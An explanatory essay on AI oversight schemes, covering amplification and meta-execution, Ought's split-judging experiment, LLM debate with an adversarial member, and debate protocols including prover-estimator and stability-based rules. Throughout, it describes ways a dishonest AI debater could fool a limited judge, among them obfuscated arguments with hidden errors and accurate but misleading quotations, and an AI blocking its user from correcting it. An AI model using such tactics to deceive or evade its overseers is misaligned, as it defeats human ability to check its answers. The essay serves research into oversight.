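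Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a mistake, not an attack on the user. He wanted to rule out the system hacking the bank undetectably to keep the user from intervening. He hoped to find a small set of reasoning skills that avoids such behaviour from the start and becomes more competent as the group grows. He agreed that a small set of skills could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors, and called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

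The reply defends the argument by narrowing it to the claim that security amplification is supposed to produce a group that doesn't turn against its users, though the group may still make mistakes. That guarantee is valuable against an AI trying to escape control. But it does little against the contractor that ran the job-training programme, which needs only a favourable verdict, even one that results from an honest misreading.

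### Whether simple questions are enough

A system that loses some skills could still be useful if it can regain them. Christiano calls a limited overseer "universal" if large enough groups of its copies can reason about anything, given access to the facts they need.

Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, because an overseer that can receive only finitely many different inputs could answer them all in advance. Any reason to doubt that a group consulting a giant table could do some task is therefore also a reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, in steps small enough to write in the table, rather than have an AI learn to reason from them.

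A game inspired by Irving gives some reason for optimism. Two debaters disagree about what a picture shows, and the judge can't see it. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears. Asked to justify this, the debater says two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the dispute is about one pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and thought the honest player could win quite easily. If so, a group could follow the same claims in reverse, from pixels to ears to a cat, without any member seeing the whole picture.

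Scientific work looks harder to divide. A researcher may need a week to absorb what others have found before adding anything new, and an agent that exists for only a few minutes would not have time. Christiano suggests that agents could divide the knowledge, each responsible for one part of a theory, but whether this works is an open question.

Flashes of insight pose a further difficulty, because a group can replace them only with something like trying many possible solutions and checking each one. Some wrong solutions may fool the checker, so splitting tasks creates a new source of adversarial inputs inside the group. The system is therefore only as secure as its method of checking. Christiano answers that agents could split up the checking too, and that checking a solution should require easier searches than finding it.

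He later tried to define universality more precisely. A group is universal if it is better informed than any computation it might have to oversee, up to some limit on the computation's size. "Better informed" is relative to an observer. Suppose a computation predicts that the job-training programme raised wages by 5% and the group predicts 1%. The group is better informed if the observer, after learning both predictions and anything else about the two sets of beliefs, still expects the truth to be close to 1%, and would also expect the group's prediction to be close to the truth for every other quantity. Such an observer wouldn't expect the computation to succeed in tricking the group.

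A low-bandwidth overseer has trouble meeting this standard. If the bandwidth restriction removes what its members know about chemistry, an observer who knows chemistry won't trust the group on chemical questions. Christiano considered judging the group from the standpoint of an equally limited observer. Such an observer might consider an AI safe even though any chemist could predict that it would cause a disaster. He thought relying on the limited observer was probably acceptable, but subtle.

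### Good members in a bad group

Step 4 of Christiano's argument assumes that a group behaves well whenever all its members do. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in an exchange with Christiano published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He compared such a group to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce sensible answers in Chinese. The person can't use the room to order the food they like, because they don't understand its answers. In the same way, agents that each handle a few words may together carry out reasoning that none of them understands, and their good intentions will then not affect it.

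Christiano replied that misalignment has specific causes, namely processes that optimise for the wrong thing, and that his approach is to keep those processes out of the group rather than to rely on good parts making a good whole. In his example, such a process could get in when a group that wants to help its user asks one agent what the user values and another which action is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the description of the user's values will be imperfect, and the best action according to it might include stopping the user from correcting it. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he suggests asking instead what the group should do, given its best guess about the user's values. An agent that answers this question can take into account that the guess may be wrong and that the user should stay in control.

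Bad behaviour could also develop through selection. Some ideas and habits will spread from agent to agent more easily than others, and over a long computation the group may fill up with ones that spread well but are bad for the user. Christiano thought further rounds of security and reliability amplification, applied to groups as well as individuals, would probably solve this, but he said he found the matter confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

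He has since become less confident in step 4. In his work on universality, he expects that a team may need extra protection because it could behave badly on some exotic inputs even if no individual member sees anything exotic. He also wrote, in a note added to the original proposal, that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. The argument from complexity therefore describes conditions under which splitting questions would make attacks harder, but nobody has shown that a real group can meet them.

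### Experiments on splitting tasks

Some of these questions can be tested by experiment, because people can play the agents. Christiano tried meta-execution for a while in the summer of 2016 as part of a programming project. This left him more optimistic about the idea, but unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. In a later relay game, groups of people tried to solve mathematics problems by passing their work from one person to the next. They found it difficult, and it was unclear whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

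Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran a larger experiment on whether people can judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and argued for the claim either way, using simpler subclaims and quotations. Another expert read the review and added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

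The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Accuracy was 65% when quotations were attached directly to the claim and 69% when there was a layer of subclaims in between. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. At the best settings for the cases with subclaims, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

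Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and three different settings of that rule gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment was too small to show whether the extra layer of subclaims helped.

At one setting the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no single short quotation showed this, and the rules allowed the opposing expert to reply only with quotations.

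In this case, splitting probably made the judges easier to fool, since someone who read the whole review would have seen what the reviewer meant. An attacker can exploit the loss of context by choosing pieces that are accurate but misleading. Christiano's measure of complexity doesn't capture this danger. For example, "Does the word 'kids' suggest that the characters are young?" is a very simple question, and a perfectly cooperative agent will answer yes. Ought suggested letting the opponent explain what is wrong in addition to quoting, and using larger trees with simpler steps. Its trees had about four steps on average, so these results can't show how a tree with thousands of steps would perform.

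### Language models with an adversary among them

More recent evidence comes from groups of language models, though it applies only by analogy. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), three models answered a question separately, read each other's answers, and revised their own over five rounds. In some groups, one model was instructed to argue confidently for a particular wrong answer.

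On hard mathematics problems, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B finished with 42% of their answers correct. Replacing one copy with an honest model from a different family raised the honest models' accuracy to 71%, but when the replacement was an adversary, accuracy fell to 22%. Among early changes of answer, 89% ended in a wrong answer with the three copies, 35% with the honest replacement and 90% with the adversary.

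A mixed group also resisted an adversary better when one was already present. Nilayam and colleagues measured how often, on problems that all the honest members had answered correctly at the start, at least one honest member had switched to a wrong answer by the end. This happened on 14% of the problems with three honest copies of Llama and on 31% when one copy was an adversary. When an honest model from another family replaced one of the two remaining honest copies, the rate fell to 6%. The three rates were closer together for GPT-4.1, at 8.7%, 9.1% and 5.4%. Part of the improvement may come from the new model switching answers less often, since it counts as one of the honest members.

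These groups work in nearly the opposite way to meta-execution. Every member reads the whole question and everything the others write, so a misleading argument reaches all of them intact. The experiment shows how much damage one member can do under those conditions, but it doesn't test whether splitting up the question would prevent that damage. It does suggest that splitting has a drawback, because the honest newcomer helped by sending the others arguments that corrected their mistakes. A scheme that lets each agent read only a few words would restrict those arguments as much as an attacker's.

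CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, is closer to Christiano's idea because the model that makes the decisions never reads untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in a document can't take it over. This too is only an analogy, because an overseer has to judge the untrusted text itself, while an agent booking a meeting can often decide what to do before anyone opens the attachments. If the job-training paper contains a false but persuasive argument, somebody in the group has to work out whether it is any good.

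## How debate exposes a false argument, and how a hidden error defeats it

In a debate, Bob's job is to work out whether Alice's argument is sound. The case for debate is that well-chosen rules make honesty the winning strategy for both sides, so training AI systems to win also trains them to tell the truth. Several theorems support this, and they differ mainly in how much computing power the honest side needs and which arguments they cover.

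### What unlimited debaters can prove to a weak judge

Irving and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in 2018. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

What H can settle depends on how many turns the debaters take. With no debaters, H has to answer the question q itself. If Alice may speak once, she can offer a piece of evidence x for H to check, such as the solution to a puzzle that H could never have solved. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when she has an x to which Bob has no good reply:

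there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Longer debates continue the pattern, with Alice and Bob choosing in turn. By a standard result in complexity theory, every problem in PSPACE takes this form if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. So if both sides play perfectly, a debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since they don't expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE.

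An example with prime numbers shows how the honest side wins. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split each disputed range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then picks the half he wants to dispute.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
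|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and then asks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so at every split at least one of Alice's counts is wrong and Bob can point to it. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to. The debate also stays short, because a range of about a million numbers needs only 20 splits.

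The 2018 paper also ran a small experiment with a weak judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, but on only 74.4% when the liar could switch to a different false digit during the debate.

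The successful lies differed from the judge's ordinary errors. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many digits, but most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The players searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, which let the liar find the judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules contributed, because players could reveal only bright pixels, and an honest player might have needed a dark one to show that part of an 8 was missing.

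### An error that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range has a false count. He can count the primes up to 16, but no known method could count the primes among numbers with hundreds of digits in any reasonable time. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues point out that for real debaters, finding the flawed subclaim may take far more computation than writing the subclaims did.

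A dishonest debater can exploit this difference. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate about whether a very large number N is prime. N is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Both can use a fast test to show that N isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice says that N is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and N into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. Whichever range Bob picks, Alice divides it again and makes the same claim about the parts.

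The AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. They had been running debates between people about physics questions, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they studied. The example with factors worried them less, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that look like it, but the false physics arguments looked much like honest ones.

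Suppose Alice's case for the job-training programme has 100 steps, all necessary, and exactly one is false. If neither debater has any idea which one, each step looks 99% likely to be true, and Bob can honestly say only that there is an error somewhere. He can challenge one step, but he will probably pick a true one, and the judge will then side with Alice. Checking ten steps gives a 10% chance of finding the error, and a 95% chance requires checking 95.

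A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden error, finding that a random step is true raises the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.25%.

Barnes and Christiano use simple logic to show how Alice can write a false argument without knowing where the error is. Let F be the false conclusion and A some statement that neither debater can settle. Alice argues for F in two steps, "A is true" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So only the second step is false if A is true, and only the first if A is false. Alice can defend each step in the same way with a new unsettled statement. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, and exactly one of them is false.

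A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because this judge never makes a mistake. A panel of judges would approve the same steps, all of which are true. How often such errors occur in good-faith arguments also matters little, because Alice chooses how to split the question. If errors that nobody can find win debates, training will reward her for producing more of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to converge on obfuscation in some settings, partly because it arose naturally in the debates between people.

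The judge could reject every long argument that might contain a hidden error. This would preserve soundness, which means that a dishonest debater can't win with a false answer. But many true conclusions also need long arguments, so debate would lose completeness, which means that an honest debater can win with a true answer. Amplification has a similar problem, because a group may split a question into subquestions that its members can't answer reliably. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate requires, among other conditions, a solution to obfuscated arguments.

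### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs much less time than either debater.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument step by step, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the steps himself, though he may have to check all of them. For an argument of T steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T, but the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

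The rules also allow cross-examination, in which a separate copy of a debater answers questions without seeing the rest of the debate. A developer can do this by giving the same language model a question without the earlier messages. It is harder to keep a lie consistent across copies that can't communicate.

People don't always agree about a step, so a second version uses probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

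Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the theorem depends on a number K that limits their combined effect. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question put to people, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows in proportion to K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step, though this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

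Doubly-efficient debate solves the problem of hidden errors for arguments that the debaters can write out in full. If Alice splits each claim into ten subclaims, she has a million claims at the bottom after six levels and ten billion after ten. The debaters in the 2018 game followed one path through this tree of claims and never had to write down the rest, but the 2023 rules require Alice to produce all of it. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

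The method therefore covers fewer problems than PSPACE, namely those whose solutions a person could verify by reading a polynomially long argument from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful AI systems may do computations for which no such argument exists. *How to Avoid Debate*, a follow-up from 2026, studies protocols that are efficient in the same sense but have one prover and no opponent. ​

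### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, lets the debaters follow a single path again. Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. His estimate for one may depend on the answers to those before it.
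3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats.
5. At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true.

In each round, the scoring compares Bob's estimate for a claim with the probability that his estimates for its subclaims imply. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the implied probability. Alice's score rises in proportion to the difference if she named its direction correctly, and falls by the same amount if she named it incorrectly. Bob's score changes by the opposite amount.

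These rules deal with the false argument of 100 steps. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99%. His estimates are consistent because he adds that if the first 99 steps are true, the last one must be false. Alice has to pick a step and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, which is zero. She doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't do better than Bob's estimates.

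*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares judging an argument with a hidden error to reviewing a program that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and perhaps the programmer can't either. The reviewer can give low probabilities to the claims that it works without finding a bug.

If Alice knew where the error was and Bob didn't, she could pick that step, say 99% was too high, and gain 0.99. The protocol therefore assumes that Bob can use whatever knowledge and methods Alice uses. In the discussion of the essay, Irving said the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. He suggested using two similar models and letting Bob see Alice's context or reasoning.

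### Which true arguments survive

The same move can help a dishonest Bob. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and Bob again gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99%. He is wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can challenge only one step at a time, and his estimate for each is off by one percentage point.

An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number ρ. A split is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each of Bob's estimates for the subclaims leads to an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the main claim. Complexity theorists call the smallest such ρ the fractional block sensitivity of the split.

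If an argument has 100 true steps and all of them are necessary, ρ is 100, so an error of 1% on each step is enough to overturn the conclusion. Suppose instead that Alice defends one of the job-training paper's statistical assumptions by saying that most of the 90 published papers on the subject support it, and 60 of them really do. To deny her a majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 15 of the 60, or a quarter of them. If he spreads his doubts evenly, he has to be off by 25 percentage points on each of the 60, so ρ is 4.

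The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that Bob can't gain by spreading a lie over several rounds. Suppose ρ is 4, there are two splits before the judge decides, and Alice's answer is right. She gets 1/64 if Bob agrees at the start, and the stakes in the next three rounds are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Bob lies by giving her answer a probability of zero, which saves him 1/64. He then has three options.

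- He can give honest estimates for the first set of subclaims. They imply that Alice is right, which contradicts his opening estimate, and he loses 1/16.
- He can keep lying at the first split and become honest at the second. To stay consistent at first, at least one of his estimates has to be off by 1/4. Alice picks that one, and he loses 1/4 of the 1/4 at stake, which is also 1/16.
- He can lie consistently until the end. His last estimate is then off by at least 1/16, and he loses that much when the judge decides.

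In each case Bob loses at least 1/16 to save 1/64, so he does better by telling the truth from the start.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, Bob would find a single hidden error about once in a million debates if he picked subclaims at random. If ρ is 4, training gets a useful signal after on the order of 4⁶ debates, or about 4,000.

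If Alice has no stable argument, she can lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, since a false answer still earns Alice nothing on average. They also show how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. With this technique, safety depends on the evidence being independent, but the protocol doesn't check that it is. For example, if 40 of the 60 supporting papers used the same faulty survey, all 40 would be wrong.

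Barnes praised the theory but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay, she objected that the stability condition rules out any argument in which every step has to be correct, because errors in such an argument can accumulate. The authors have since revised the definition, and a July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the original main theorem. The new definition allows such an argument, but its ρ equals the number of steps in each split, so debate has no advantage over picking steps at random.

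Her objection therefore still seems right in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on evidence. This would help with mathematics, but an empirical argument can also depend on every one of its steps. The job-training paper is wrong if its wage data are wrong, even if many other papers support its statistical methods.

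### Why the guarantee is only an average

The proof that a dishonest Alice can't profit constructs Bob's estimates by repeated correction. The initial estimates give every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice has a way to tell the estimates from the truth, on average over the questions, the proof adjusts them to remove that advantage. The number of adjustments has a fixed limit, so Bob's final strategy takes only moderately more computation than Alice's.

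Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find one. The work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split. Ten subclaims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but the 90 papers have 2⁹⁰, far too many for Bob to handle this way.

The proof adjusts Bob's estimates to Alice's particular dishonest strategy, so his honest reply depends on that strategy. If she finds a new way to split questions, the old estimates may no longer work. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here, Alice must be the one who commits. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, Bob can dispute a half with a false count whatever Alice does.

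To imitate this order in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. It is uncertain whether ordinary training can keep Bob adapted, and a first attempt with language models didn't produce the behaviour that the theory predicts.

The proof also measures Alice's advantage over a distribution of questions, so Bob's estimates can be badly wrong on a particular one. An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ per debate, where d is the number of splits. If Alice answers only a fraction of the questions correctly, she earns at most that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term η that Bob can reduce with more computation. With ρ = 4 and two splits, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is 1/64.

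Suppose Alice lies about one rare kind of question that makes up a thousandth of the training data. The limit on her average reward falls by only a thousandth of 1/64, or about 0.000016. If η is larger than that, the theorem doesn't guarantee that lying lowers her reward. The rules that Li and colleagues published in 2026 give a guarantee for every question, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was necessary.

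## Debate rules with a guarantee for every question

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published debate rules that drop the probability estimates of prover-estimator debate and protect the honest side on every question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob checks whether a few wrong answers could overturn her conclusion and, if the argument passes, picks a subclaim at random for her to defend. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true.

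### Why a liar has to lie often

Suppose a statistical assumption in the job-training paper counts as sound if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. Only 49 do, but Alice says the assumption is sound. The debate goes like this.

1. Alice lists the 99 papers and says, for each one, whether it supports the assumption. Her answers must imply her conclusion, or she loses at once.
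2. Bob calculates ρ, the number that measures how easily small errors in the answers can flip the conclusion. If ρ is above a limit that the developer set in advance, Alice loses.
3. If the argument passes, Bob picks one paper at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice then has to defend her answer about that paper by splitting it into subclaims, and steps 1 to 3 repeat.
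4. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Alice needs only one lie to raise the number of supporting papers from 49 to 50. But if she claims exactly 50, her conclusion fails if any one of those 50 answers is wrong, and ρ is 50. With a limit of 4, Bob can reject this argument without reading any of the papers. To avoid that, Alice has to claim a larger majority, which requires another lie for each paper she adds.

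| Papers that Alice says support the assumption | False answers among them | ρ | Chance that Bob picks a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, she has to claim at least 66 papers, or two-thirds of the total. Bob's chance of picking a false answer is then at least a quarter.

If all 99 subclaims must be true for the conclusion to hold, ρ is 99 and the argument fails the test. This is how the rules deal with obfuscated arguments, such as the false argument that a huge number is prime. Alice loses even though nobody can find the factor, but she would also lose with the same argument if the number were prime.

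### Fractional block sensitivity

ρ is formally called fractional block sensitivity, a term from the theory of how many pieces of an input a program must read. A set of Alice's answers is sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse her conclusion. When she claims 66 papers, any 17 of those 66 answers form a sensitive set.

To calculate ρ, give each sensitive set B a weight w_B of zero or more. The total weight should be as large as possible, but the sets that contain any one answer may not have a combined weight above 1:

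maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive sets B,
subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the sets that contain answer i, for every i

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits on other sums. If every subclaim has to be true, each answer is a sensitive set by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total for 99 subclaims is 99. In the majority example the sets overlap, and sets that contain the same paper have to share its limit of 1. Equal weights on all the sets of 17 can bring each of the 66 papers exactly to that limit. Since each set's weight counts towards 17 papers, the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

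Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight tᵢ of zero or more on each answer:

minimise Σ tᵢ over all answers i,
subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the answers in B, for every sensitive set B

Bob solves the dual and picks answer i with probability

pᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ

In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the 33 papers that Alice says don't support the assumption get zero. Bob can ignore those 33, because Alice would only have weakened her own case by wrongly denying that a paper supports her. He therefore picks each of the 66 with probability 1/66.

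Duality also makes it hard for either debater to lie about ρ. If Bob complains that an argument is too sensitive, he can list sensitive sets with weights that obey the limits, and the total of those weights is a lower bound on ρ. Alice can respond with weights on her answers that meet the dual's conditions, and their total is an upper bound on ρ.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as fractional versions of a packing problem and a hitting problem. The two problems have different solutions when restricted to whole numbers. At most three sets of 17 papers fit among the 66 without overlapping, but it takes 50 papers to include at least one from every possible set of 17. Being certain of finding a false answer therefore requires checking 50 papers, although a single random check finds one about a quarter of the time.

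The weights can also be used directly as probabilities. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a checker that looks up each answer i with probability tᵢ and objects if any answer it looks up is wrong. In the example, this checker would look up about 3.9 papers on average and catch Alice 64% of the time.

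For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry. A more complicated rule might treat every subclaim differently, and 99 answers have 2⁹⁹ subsets, too many to list. The rule for combining subclaims therefore has to be simple enough for Bob to find the weights without listing every subset.

### From one split to three

The guarantee against lying follows from the dual. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Her answers imply it, but the true answers imply the opposite, so the answers she got wrong form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the total weight of all answers is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

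If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to her next split. After d splits, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending a false claim is at least

1/ρᵈ

Alice loses in either case, because the person at the end will disagree with a false answer. The proof holds regardless of how Alice chose her lies, how much computing power she has, or whether she knows which of her answers are wrong.

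An honest Alice wins every time if she has a stable argument, whichever subclaims Bob chooses. Her true answers imply her conclusion, ρ stays within the limit, and the person agrees with her about whichever claim comes last. Being right about the original question isn't enough, because she also needs to know the answer to every subclaim she lists.

With three levels of splits and 99 subclaims per split, the tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom, and a person checking the whole tree would have to judge all of them. In one debate, Alice has to answer only 297 subclaims and the person judges one. If ρ is at most 4, a single debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, so the chance of missing it in n independent debates is at most (63/64)ⁿ. This falls below 1% when n reaches 293, so 293 human judgements are enough to catch a false conclusion with at least 99% probability.

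Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but its debaters would have to work through the complete tree.

The saving depends heavily on ρ. If Alice could use majorities of 50 to 49 at all three splits, reaching 99% confidence would take about 576,000 debates. If every subclaim had to be true, it would take about 4.5 million, which is several times the number of judgements needed to check each claim at the bottom once. Adding splits also greatly increases the number of debates, even when ρ is small. With a ρ of 4 and ten splits, a developer would need about 4.8 million.

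A 1/64 chance of losing gives Alice only a weak reason to be honest. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, an honest answer earns her 1 and a false one earns up to 63/64 (0.984) on average. The developer can widen the gap by running 293 debates on each question and rewarding Alice only if she wins them all. A false answer then earns at most 0.01 on average, but each training question needs 293 human judgements.

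### Why other rules can't do much better

When Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, they left open whether its stability condition was necessary. Li and colleagues prove that some condition of this kind is necessary within the same framework. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree of claims from the start and can question Alice at any length, but it can learn whether a claim at the bottom is true only by asking the human-judgment oracle.

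Suppose ρ is at least 4 at each of three splits, and the checker may ask the oracle m questions. For any plan the checker follows, some pattern of human judgements reverses the conclusion and will probably be missed. The probability that the checker accepts the conclusion can differ by at most m/64 between the true case and the false one, so the checker must ask at least 63 questions to be right 99% of the time in both cases. The protocol uses 293 questions, which is of the same order.

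The proof uses the packing weights to show that any plan for asking questions gives some sensitive set little attention. If a liar picks a sensitive set at random, in proportion to the packing weights, each claim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in it. The set therefore receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention on average, so at least one set must receive that little. The same reasoning gives a neglected set at the next level below each subclaim in that set. After three levels, the result is a set of bottom claims that receives at most 1/64 of the attention. Reversing the true answers to exactly those claims changes the conclusion, and the checker can notice only by asking about one of them.

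The limit on m includes any questions that Bob asks the oracle on his own, so doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob goes through the steps himself, is not a counterexample.

The lower bound applies separately to each tree of claims, so no rule can do better than the bound on any tree, easy or hard. It assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. If 99 subclaims all depended on the same question, one answer would settle them. Alice can also still look for a different argument with a smaller ρ.

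### Which worst cases the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any question and any strategy Alice uses, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to her as he does in prover-estimator debate. An Alice who lies about only one rare kind of question still loses at least one debate in 64 on each such question. Bob's choice depends only on the combining rule and Alice's list of answers. Where the weights are easy to calculate, an ordinary program could make the choice, and clever wording wouldn't influence it.

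But training may not make use of a guarantee for every question. If the rare kind of question makes up a thousandth of the training questions and Bob catches a lie once in 64 debates, Alice may lose for lying about it only once in 64,000 debates. A model could finish training having seldom or never been penalized for lying on these questions.

The theorems also don't explain how the debaters learn to play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters know the range of possible judges but not which one they face, and after each debate they see the verdict but never the correct answer. For some sets of judges, competing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating ones succeed after a fixed number of mistakes. The model differs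 from Li and colleagues' protocol, but it is relevant to their theorem, which requires an honest Alice to know the answers to her subclaims. Punishing false answers isn't enough to ensure that she learns them.

The guarantee assumes that two parts of the debate are correct. One is the oracle, so the guarantee gives no protection if a person misjudges the last claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents a protocol for a person and a language model that instead treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

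The other is the rule for combining subclaims. Li and colleagues require it to give the right conclusion whenever the subanswers are right, and they let it reject any split that is hard to verify. In the example, the 99 papers must be the right ones to count. If Alice could leave out unfavourable papers, she could answer truthfully about every paper on her list and still reach a false conclusion, and Bob's random checks would find nothing wrong. An attacker would therefore do better to corrupt the list than to lie about the papers on it, and the protocol depends on people being able to recognise a bad list.

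### True arguments that fail the stability test

The biggest practical drawback is that Bob rejects some true arguments. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption. Eleven wrong answers would overturn that majority, so ρ is 60/11, or about 5.5, and an honest Alice fails a test with a limit of 4. The developer could raise the limit to 6, but reaching 99% confidence over three splits would then take 993 debates instead of 293.

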